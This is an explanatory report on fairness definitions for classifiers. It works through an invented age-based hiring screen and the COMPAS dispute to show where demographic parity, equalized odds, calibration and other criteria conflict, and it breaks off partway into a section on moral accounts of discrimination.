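# Fair classification by age, gender and other protected attributes: definitions, legal duties and the difficulty of invariance

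## Classifiers, protected attributes and a running example

Fair classification is the study of whether automatic decisions about people treat groups, such as women and men or younger and older people, as law and morality require. Employers use programs to screen job applicants, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care. Much of the difficulty arises because a program can treat two groups differently even when its input doesn't include who belongs to which group.

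Hiring is a convenient example because the pressure to automate it is easy to see. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates and that, by one count, personnel departments can choose among more than 250 AI tools.

### From labelled examples to a decision

A classifier is a rule that takes the available facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the facts as X, the unknown outcome as Y and the guess as Ŷ = f(X), where f is the classifier. In a hiring screen, X might include an applicant's qualifications, past employers and years in each post. Y is 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 if not.

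A learning algorithm usually builds f from labelled examples, which are past cases where both X and Y are on record. An employer's examples are typically people it hired, each with the rating a manager later gave them. The algorithm starts from an adjustable formula r(x), compares its output with the recorded outcomes, and changes the formula to shrink the gap. One common measure of the gap is the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the examples.

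With unlimited data, the best formula under this measure would be a lookup table that gives, for every possible x, the share of people with those facts who turned out well. But twenty yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, and an employer will have seen only a few of them. The algorithm therefore has to extrapolate from similar people, and who counts as similar depends on the patterns in the records, including patterns tied to age or sex.

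The number r(x) is the person's score. The employer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and passing everyone above it. The right threshold depends on the loss from each of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the score is a sound estimate of the probability that someone would do well, passing an unsuitable person causes a loss of c₁, and rejecting a suitable one causes a loss of c₂. Passing an applicant with score r then has an expected loss of (1 − r)c₁, and rejecting them has an expected loss of r·c₂. Passing has the lower expected loss when r is greater than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). This threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal, and 0.8 if a bad hire causes four times the loss of a missed good one.

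A score of 0.7 can be entirely accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it do well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains with the example of reoffending, but the score doesn't identify which individuals will do well.

### Protected attributes, and why age is an awkward one

Complaints that a classifier is unfair concern protected attributes rather than sorting itself, since every classifier sorts people. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as age, sex or race, on which law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend. They are usually written as A.

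*Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses left-handedness to explain why these characteristics matter more than others. An employer who turned away left-handed applicants would be acting arbitrarily, but those applicants could work elsewhere, and their schooling, credit and housing would not suffer. People have lost opportunities in all of these areas at once because of their race or gender. If the same happened to left-handed people, handedness would deserve the same concern. Legislators have followed roughly this reasoning in choosing which attributes to protect. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) gathered the attributes named in anti-discrimination law and human rights instruments around the world and sorted them into seven families: gender and sexual identity, racial and ethnic origin, socioeconomic status, religion and opinion, family,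 disability and health, and age.

Datasets usually record sex as one of a few categories, and for most people the entry never changes, whereas age is a quantity that increases for everyone. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that retired uniformed state police officers at 50. One of its reasons for giving age less constitutional protection than race was that old age "marks a stage that each of us will reach" in a normal lifespan. The National Academies' *Understanding the Aging Workforce* (2022) notes that in personnel data from a single organization, age is correlated with generation, years with the employer and experience, and that each of these four may affect a person's treatment differently.

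Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, object that most fairness research assumes categorical attributes, although age is "not naturally categorical". Comparing age groups requires dividing the age scale. *Fair Enough?* (2023) lists single years, equal slices of the data and everyday age bands as options, and warns that the choice can change the finding. For example, people under 30 may fare no worse than people over 60, even though those between 20 and 25 fare much worse than those between 60 and 65.

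The example below uses a cutoff of 40, the age at which protection begins under the main US federal statute on age discrimination in employment. This cutoff is a convention. Charness (2023), in *At What Age are Workers too Old?*, contrasts it with a newspaper report that workers over 35 in China are already considered less worthy of a job.

### Two thousand applicants

An imaginary employer screens 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over. In the younger group, 500 would do the job well. In the older group, according to the records, the number is 300. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%.

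Comparing each decision with the outcome puts every applicant into one of four cells. Among applicants who pass the screen, those who would do the job well are true positives and the rest are false positives. Among those the screen rejects, the ones who would do well are false negatives and the rest are true negatives. "Positive" only means the outcome that the classifier is meant to detect. The textbook page *Machine Learning Preliminaries* notes that in fraud detection, the positive cases are the frauds. A confusion table shows these four counts, and the employer's two tables are side by side below.

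| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Would do the job well, according to the records** | 500 | 300 |
| Passed (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| **Would not do the job well, according to the records** | 500 | 700 |
| Passed (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| **All who passed** | 500 | 380 |
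| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% |

The last four rows divide different cells by different totals. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that passes (380 of 1,000 in the older group). The true positive rate is the share of suitable people who pass (240 of 300), and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people who pass (140 of 700). Positive predictive value is the share of those who pass who are suitable (240 of 380). The screen has the same error rates in both groups, but it passes a smaller share of older applicants, and the older applicants who pass are less likely to be suitable than the younger ones who pass. Formal definitions of fairness are attempts to specify which of these quantities a fair screen should equalize.

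A column can also combine subgroups with very different selection rates. Suppose that 600 of the older applicants are between 40 and 54 and that 300 of them pass, the same 50% as in the younger group. That leaves 80 passes among the 400 people aged 55 or over, a selection rate of 20%, yet the figures in the table would be the same.

These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real older workers. Research shows no consistent link between age and performance, according to the National Academies. It does show that the result can depend on who measures performance. Waldman and Avolio published the first meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in 1986, drawing on 13 studies. Older workers were more productive by objective measures and their peers rated them higher, but their supervisors' ratings fell with age. Three years later, a meta-analysis of 65 studies found no relationship.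 In *Curvilinear Relationships Between Age and Job Performance*, Karanika-Murray, Van Veldhoven and colleagues (2024) still call the evidence inconclusive and also note that objective measures and supervisors' ratings give different results.

The outcomes in the example are based on past managers' ratings. This is realistic, because research on job performance has almost always relied on supervisors' ratings, as *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out. Those ratings have known biases, including age effects. An algorithm that learns from biased ratings reproduces the bias, and the confusion table will not reveal it, because the same ratings are used as the true outcomes in the table.

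Suppose managers gave poor ratings to 100 older people who in fact did the job well, and the screen passes 20 of them, the same 20% as among everyone else with a poor rating. The older group then contains 400 suitable people, of whom 260 pass. Their true positive rate is 65%, against 80% for the younger group, although the employer's records show equal rates. The example also assumes that the employer knows how the people it rejected would have performed, which no real employer does.

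### What it could mean to ignore age

Many screens are neural networks. Such a network takes the application as a list of numbers, computes a second list from it, then a third from the second, and so on. Each new number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous list, passed through a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The network computes the score from the last of these lists, which is its representation of the applicant, written Z. Z might contain 64 numbers for an application of thousands of words.

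Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the recorded outcomes, and nobody assigns a meaning to any number in Z. One of these numbers may rise with the length of a person's career, and so with age, because that helped the network match the managers' ratings. Anything that influences the score does so through Z.

Now suppose the employer announces that its screen ignores age. People use that phrase for three different things.

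Ignoring age may mean withholding the applicant's age from the network. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masked personal information in résumés before the models under study scored them. This measure is easy to apply and verify, but *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismissed "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective, because other features can reveal what the employer has left out. For example, a CV with no date of birth usually still has a graduation year. A permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute is called a proxy.

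Or the employer may mean that the decision stays the same when someone changes only the age. A swap test checks this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran one for race on language models, using pairs of résumés identical except for the candidate's name. A network with no age field passes automatically, since there is nothing to edit. If there is an age field, the tester must decide what else to change with it. Suppose a 35-year-old graduated at 22. Changing their age to 60 but leaving the graduation year alone implies that they graduated at 47, and the network's response to that unusual career may reveal little about how it treats ordinary 60-year-olds.

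The most demanding claim is that Z, the set of internal numbers, carries no trace of age. To test it, an auditor trains a second classifier, called a probe, to predict age from Z and checks whether it does better than guessing. Störck and colleagues describe null-space projection, a common way to work towards removing such traces. The method finds the direction in the space of the data, or of a network's internal numbers, that best predicts the protected attribute, then removes all variation along it. Other directions may still predict the attribute, so the method repeats these steps. Their own version handles continuous attributes.

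The screen in the table could ignore the age field and pass every swap test but still fail this last requirement. An observer who knows only that an applicant passed can guess "under 40" and be right for 500 of 880 people, or 57%. For rejected applicants, the guess "40 or over" is right for 620 of 1,120, or 55%. The decision therefore contains some information about age, and because the network computes the decision from Z, Z must contain at least as much. To remove this information completely, the employer would have to pass both groups at the same rate, although the base rate in its records is 50% for one and 30% for the other.

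By the end, the reader will be able to decide in what sense a given screening tool should ignore age, and to check a vendor's claim that it does. It is harder to decide whether to remove age information from the network, which reduces accuracy, or to leave the network unchanged and correct its decisions afterwards.

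## The formal definitions of fairness and where they conflict

An employer that wants its screen to be fair has to define fairness precisely enough to check. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) counts dozens of definitions and finds no consensus on the right one. Much of the disagreement goes back to a program used in the American criminal courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It scores people from 1 to 10 based on their answers to a survey, and judges have used the scores in bail hearings. Race is not one of its inputs. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* recounts that in May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

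ProPublica compared COMPAS's mistakes for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. These are false positive rates, because "positive" here means a prediction of reoffending. A false positive can keep someone in jail, unlike in hiring, where it gets someone a job. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

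Northpointe replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong quantities. It showed that defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Flores and colleagues separately replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues disputed the gap in error rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. Error rates differed between Black and white defendants at ProPublica's cut-off for higher risk, a score above 4, and also at the cut-off of 7 that some critics preferred. They differed because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in these records reoffended. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool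 cannot satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness.

### Definitions that compare groups

The simplest definitions use only the four cells of the confusion table. A is the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the decision. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that someone in group a passes.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

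The employer's screen fails demographic parity because it passes 50% of applicants under 40 but 38% of those aged 40 or over. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that demographic parity is equivalent to proportional representation, in which each group's share of the passes matches its share of the applicants. Applicants aged 40 or over are half of the employer's pool but 43% of those who pass.

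Since Y does not appear in the formula, the employer can check demographic parity without knowing who would have done the job well. This helps when the only evidence is a manager's rating, but it also means a very bad classifier can satisfy it. In an example from de Raaij, each group has four members, two of them qualified. A classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other selects two people from each, so it satisfies demographic parity.

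Equal opportunity, a definition from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, takes the outcome into account. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

A suitable applicant should have the same chance of passing at any age. The screen satisfies this, at 80% in both groups. Equalized odds adds a matching requirement for unsuitable people, equal false positive rates:

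P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

The screen's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds as well. COMPAS fails both halves of the definition.

Writers sometimes misdefine the false positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness divides the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait by the number predicted to have it, but the correct denominator is the number who lack the trait. The entry's fraction is the false discovery rate, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value. For applicants under 40, both rates happen to be 20%, because 500 pass and 500 are unsuitable. For older applicants, the false positive rate is 140/700, or 20%, while the false discovery rate is 140/380, or 37%. A reader using the entry's definition would conclude that the screen fails equalized odds. They would also be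 unable to make sense of the COMPAS dispute, because Northpointe said that COMPAS had equal false discovery rates.

Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

Compared with equal opportunity, Y and Ŷ have changed places. The screen fails predictive parity, with 80% against 63%.

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) use seven definitions of this kind. They treat equal false positive rates as a separate definition, called predictive equality. False omission rate parity requires rejected applicants in each group to be equally likely to have been suitable. Overall accuracy equality requires the same share of correct decisions across groups, and treatment equality requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives. In the table, TP, FP, FN and TN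 are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| Definition | What must be equal | Under 40 | 40 or over | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% | No |
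| False omission rate parity | FN / (FN + TN) | 20% | 10% | No |
| Overall accuracy equality | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Treatment equality | FN / FP | 1.00 | 0.43 | No |

Many papers use a more abstract vocabulary. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) sets it out. Independence, another name for demographic parity, means that the decision carries no information about the group. Separation, or equalized odds, means that the decision carries no information about the group beyond what the true outcome already reveals. Sufficiency means that once the decision is known, knowing the group does not help predict the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency means both equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. Benger and Ligett call this pair "predictive parity", whereas Chouldechova and this report use the term for equal positive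 predictive values alone.

### Calibrated scores

Calibration is a property of scores rather than decisions. A score S is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every group a and every score s that occurs in it. Of the older applicants who score 0.6, six in ten should be suitable, and likewise for the younger ones. Chouldechova's version is weaker. It requires only that the share be the same in both groups, which suits COMPAS, since a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability.

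More than one set of scores could produce this confusion table. The following set gives exactly the employer's decisions with a single threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Under 40 | Of whom suitable | 40 or over | Of whom suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 320 | 192 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 16 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, yet the decisions fail predictive parity. All the younger applicants who pass have a score of 0.8, while most of the older ones have 0.6, and the decision doesn't distinguish between these scores. Benger and Ligett note that this happens in general, even if every score is the true probability of a good outcome. Applying a single threshold preserves independence or separation if the scores satisfy it, but does not preserve sufficiency.

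Raising the threshold to 0.8 for everyone would make the positive predictive value 80% in both groups. But only 60 older applicants would pass, including 48 of the 300 suitable ones, so their true positive rate would be 16%, compared with 80% for the younger group. False omission rates would still differ, at 20% and 27%. Benger and Ligett's algorithm finds the best decisions that give both groups the same positive predictive value and the same false omission rate, but it may need different rules for the two groups and a lottery among people with the same score.

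### Definitions that compare individuals

Equal rates for two groups are compatible with quite arbitrary treatment of the people in them. Other definitions therefore compare one person with another.

Unawareness requires that the classifier not use the protected attribute A. If x is the rest of a person's record, the decision must have the form Ŷ = f(x), so two people with the same x always get the same decision. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this too permissive, because x can still contain proxies for A. COMPAS satisfies unawareness with respect to race, and the hiring screen would satisfy it with respect to age if it had no age field.

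Leaving information out can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) simulated a lender with data from a US household survey and compared people with at most a secondary education to those with more. Using all of the more than 1,800 features, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy people in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group. Without the sensitive features, it approved 60.3% and 51.8%. The gap narrowed, but fewer creditworthy people in both groups got loans, and the lender's losses rose.

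Dwork and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which appeared at a conference in 2012. Their principle is that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar decisions. Applying it requires a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if they are interchangeable for the purposes of the job. It also requires a classifier M that can give each person a probability of passing instead of a flat yes or no. The classifier satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair of people,

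D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart their chances are. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. With two possible decisions, D is simply the difference between the two probabilities of passing. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

A sharp threshold rarely meets this condition. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores in the table above. An applicant who scores 0.6 always passes and one who scores 0.2 never does, so their chances differ by 1 although their scores differ by 0.4. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of passing equals their score would be individually fair. It would pass 50% of the younger group and 30% of the older group, since those are the average scores. This would violate demographic parity by more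 than the current screen does.

Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the groups are close together. They measure closeness by the Earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. For these scores, this distance is 0.2, which equals the gap in selection rates that the lottery produces.

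Choosing the distance d is difficult. De Raaij observes that it is unclear which features should count and how to define closeness on them, and suggests asking people to judge how similar pairs of individuals are, then learning a distance from their answers. An employer who considers five and twenty years of experience nearly equivalent for a job will choose a different distance from one who does not, and the two may disagree about whether the same screening process is fair. A classifier that gives everybody the same chance satisfies the condition under any distance, but is useless for selection.

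Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), compares a person with who they would have been in another group. To make that comparison, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations stating which facts about a person produce which others. Whatever the equations leave unexplained goes into background variables, written U. A prediction is counterfactually fair if

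P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every alternative value a′. On the right-hand side the analyst keeps the person's U, sets A to a′, and recomputes everything that A affects, including the decision.

Suppose the model sets years of experience equal to age minus 22, minus any years out of work. A 35-year-old with 11 years of experience must have spent two years out of work, which is her U. At 60, with the same U, she would have 36 years of experience. If the screen's decision changes when it receives the new figures, it is not counterfactually fair to her. A swap test that edited only the age field would leave her with 11 years of experience at 60. A screen that used only years out of work would make the same decision both times. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates the general rule that a prediction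 is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not affect, directly or through other variables. For age, that excludes graduation year, length of career and much of the rest of a CV, unless the analyst first extracts the part that age does not explain.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, acknowledges that applying the definition requires someone to formulate a causal model. A confusion table cannot supply that model, but it can hint at whether a screen is counterfactually fair. If the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, a counterfactually fair screen must select both groups at the same rate, so the employer's screen would fail. Defrance and De Bie cite Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), who found counterfactual fairness and demographic parity to be basically equivalent.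 The assumption of equal distributions is doubtful for real applicants. People who look for a new job at 55 may differ from those who look for one at 30 in ways that their age did not cause, and in that case unequal selection rates do not establish whether the screen is counterfactually fair.

### Chouldechova's identity

The conflict between ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN suitable people, of whom TPR × pN pass, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also contains (1 − p)N unsuitable people, of whom FPR × (1 − p)N pass, where FPR is the false positive rate. If a share PPV of those who pass are suitable, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

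FPR × (1 − p)N = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova writes the last factor as 1 minus the false negative rate, which equals the TPR. The identity holds for any classifier and for a human recruiter. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a classifier that makes no false positives and one that finds no true positives.

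Suppose the employer wanted a positive predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the younger group and 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%, for the older group. If the 240 suitable older applicants who pass are to make up 80% of the older group's passes, only 60 unsuitable ones can pass. The present screen passes 140 unsuitable ones. With the scores above, moving the threshold would not reduce that number to 60 while still passing the 240, because the screen would have to be better at telling suitable older applicants from unsuitable ones.

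No screen could keep the older group's false positive rate at 20% and also achieve a positive predictive value of 80%. With 140 false positives, that predictive value would require 560 true positives, but the group has only 300 suitable members.

For COMPAS, the base rate p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend (72.0% against 52.3%), which raises this ratio. The identity then gives positive predictive values of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which are close, as Northpointe maintained, though not identical.

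So, given Northpointe's criterion, the base rates account for much of the disparity that ProPublica found. But it doesn't follow from the base rates that Northpointe had to adopt that criterion. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, some of ProPublica's reporters made this reply at the time and argued that developers could reduce the gap in error rates if they aimed to.

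### The impossibility theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can satisfy three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people with a negative outcome. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equalized odds from decisions to scores.

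The proof is short enough to run on the employer's applicants. Let x be the average score of unsuitable people and y the average score of suitable people. If the scores are balanced, x and y are the same in both groups. If they are also calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of suitable people in it, because that is true at every score level. This gives one equation for each group:

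500x + 500y = 500 for applicants under 40,

700x + 300y = 300 for applicants aged 40 or over.

The equation for the younger group gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the other equation gives 400x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unsuitable person scores 0 and every suitable person scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, both groups would yield the same equation, and many values of x and y would satisfy it.

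The calibrated scores in the table above are not perfect predictions, so they cannot be balanced. Suitable applicants average 0.68 in the younger group and 0.54 in the older one, while unsuitable applicants average 0.32 and 0.20. Older people who would do the job well get lower scores on average than younger people who would, even though each score means the same thing at every age.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Northpointe's own analysis gave COMPAS an AUC of about 0.7, which is far from perfect prediction. It means that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so settling for approximate fairness does not remove the problem.

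Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score satisfies them, but such a score is uninformative. A more informative score may still treat the groups very differently. In an example adapted from de Raaij, the probability of repaying a loan is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0.25 and 0.75 in another, so both groups have a base rate of 50%. If a bank knows these probabilities exactly and lends only to people whose probability is above 0.75, it lends to about 44% of the people in the first group who would repay and to nobody in the second.

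If demographic parity means equal average scores, the theorem also rules it out for calibrated scores when groups have different base rates, because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate.

### What can hold together

Defrance and De Bie asked which of their seven definitions a classifier can satisfy at once when base rates differ. They counted a combination as possible if the confusion tables could still vary over a real range of values, for a real range of base rates. Every pair passed this test. Of the 35 combinations of three, only five did:

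- demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality
- equal opportunity, predictive equality and overall accuracy equality
- equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality
- predictive equality, false omission rate parity and treatment equality
- predictive parity, false omission rate parity and overall accuracy equality

No combination of four is possible. Together with seven pairs that cannot take a third member, these five make twelve maximal sets.

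The employer's screen satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and overall accuracy equality, with an accuracy of 80% in both groups. Its accuracy is equal across the groups only because it classifies 80% of suitable people and 80% of unsuitable people correctly, so the mix of the two does not affect its accuracy. If it classified 90% of unsuitable people correctly instead, it would still satisfy equalized odds, but its accuracy would be 85% for the younger group and 87% for the older one.

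The hypothetical screen with false positive rates of 20% and 8.6% satisfies equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality. It makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives among younger applicants, and 60 of each among older ones, so the ratio of false negatives to false positives is 1 in both groups. Any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity also satisfies treatment equality, because equal opportunity requires the same ratio of false negatives to true positives in both groups, and predictive parity requires the same ratio of false positives to true positives.

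The combination of demographic parity with equalized odds is possible only in a technical sense. Bargh and colleagues show why. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their selection rates is

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR),

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. For the employer's screen this is 0.2 × 0.6, which is the 12-point gap between 50% and 38%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case a suitable person is no more likely to pass than an unsuitable one, and the employer might as well draw lots. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that the classifier would be essentially random, and that other researchers call such a combination incompatible for that reason.

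Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with an imaginary bank that sorts mortgage applications by age group. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 10% would repay on time, and of 6,000 more experienced workers, 33% would. Selecting 30% of each group at random satisfies both definitions, since selection rates and error rates are then equal across the groups. A classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups selects 34% of the younger applicants and 43% of the experienced workers. If the bank brings both selection rates to 30% and keeps the true positive rates at 70%, the false positive rates become 26% for the younger applicants and 10% for the experienced workers.

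The hiring employer faces a similar choice. With the scores in the table, it could raise the older group's selection rate to 50% by also passing 120 of the people who score 0.2, of whom about 24 would be suitable. The older group's true positive rate would then be 88% and its false positive rate 34%, compared with 80% and 20% for the younger group.

*On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows that calibrated scores are compatible with equal rates of one kind of error across groups, such as false negatives, but not of more than one. According to the summary of this result in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, achieving that equality means making predictions worse for one group without improving them for any other.

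Reich and Vijaykumar require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. This can avoid the conflict because the impossibility theorems apply when one output, either the score or the decision, has to satisfy both. For example, the employer's scores are calibrated within groups, and a shared threshold of 0.5 gives decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Positive predictive values still differ between groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

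More generally, Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores with a shared threshold t if and only if every group's positive predictive value is at least t and every group's false omission rate is below t. For the employer's decisions, the lowest positive predictive value is 63% and the highest false omission rate is 20%. The threshold could therefore be anything above 20% and up to 63%, including the 50% that suits an employer for whom both mistakes cost the same. An employer for whom a bad hire costs four times as much as a missed good one needs a threshold of 80%, and these decisions could not come from calibrated scores at that threshold. That employer would need a screen with a true positive rate at least 9.3 times its false positive rate in both groups, and the current ratio is 4. More informative data can make such a screen possible.

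The two researchers also applied their method to the COMPAS data, with a threshold of 0.54. The resulting scores were calibrated for both Black and white defendants, and the decisions had equal error rates. To achieve this, they had to adjust the original scores separately for each race and partly at random, which generally makes scores less accurate. Equal error rates are also guaranteed only if the person who receives the scores does nothing except apply the threshold. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* objects that a judge may not be able to decide that way in practice.

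The same article describes classifiers that can refer some cases to a human. Such a classifier could, for example, decide only a subset of cases in which both groups have the same base rate, and satisfy both calibration and balance on those cases. The human would still have to decide the remaining cases, and the theorem also applies to human predictions.

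## Moral reasons for non-discrimination, and which definition each supports

The employer's screen satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Which of the two matters more is a moral question, and the answer depends on why discrimination is wrong. *Relative notions of fairness* describes six accounts of that wrong and treats none as complete, since each misses some cases that most people would condemn.

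### What makes discrimination wrong

Perhaps the most common objection to discrimination is that the trait is irrelevant to the decision. For example, an accountant's gender has no bearing on her ability to do the job. This objection doesn't apply when a protected attribute predicts the outcome, as it sometimes does. In the employer's records, the older group has the lower base rate, so age is evidence about an applicant, and someone who objects only to irrelevant traits has no reason to object to an employer using it.

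A 58-year-old may still protest that the employer is judging her by what other people over 40 did. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer answered this complaint in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), a defence of accurate generalisation. A recruiter who looks at her test results instead of her age is also generalising, from how earlier people with those results performed, and nobody can predict a stranger's performance without some generalisation. The remaining objection is to needlessly coarse generalisations. For example, a fire service that turns away all women because fewer women meet its strength requirement could give every applicant a fitness test instead.

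According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eidelson takes a middle position. He holds that decision-makers may use group averages if they also consider the choices that set a person apart, such as the 58-year-old's decision to retrain last year. The complaint may have more force in criminal justice. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing people based on predictions infringes their right to be treated as individuals, and that making the predictions fairer does not help.

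Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, argues that discrimination is wrong when a decision demeans people by expressing that they are inferior. This account suits automatic screening better than one based on prejudice, because prejudice depends on the decision-maker's beliefs and a network has no beliefs about older people. But rejected applicants may never learn that their age counted, and it is unclear what a hidden weight in a network expresses. Hellman's defenders can reply that the meaning of an act depends on its social setting, not on whether the victim finds out. People who interpret the setting differently will then disagree about whether the act was wrong.

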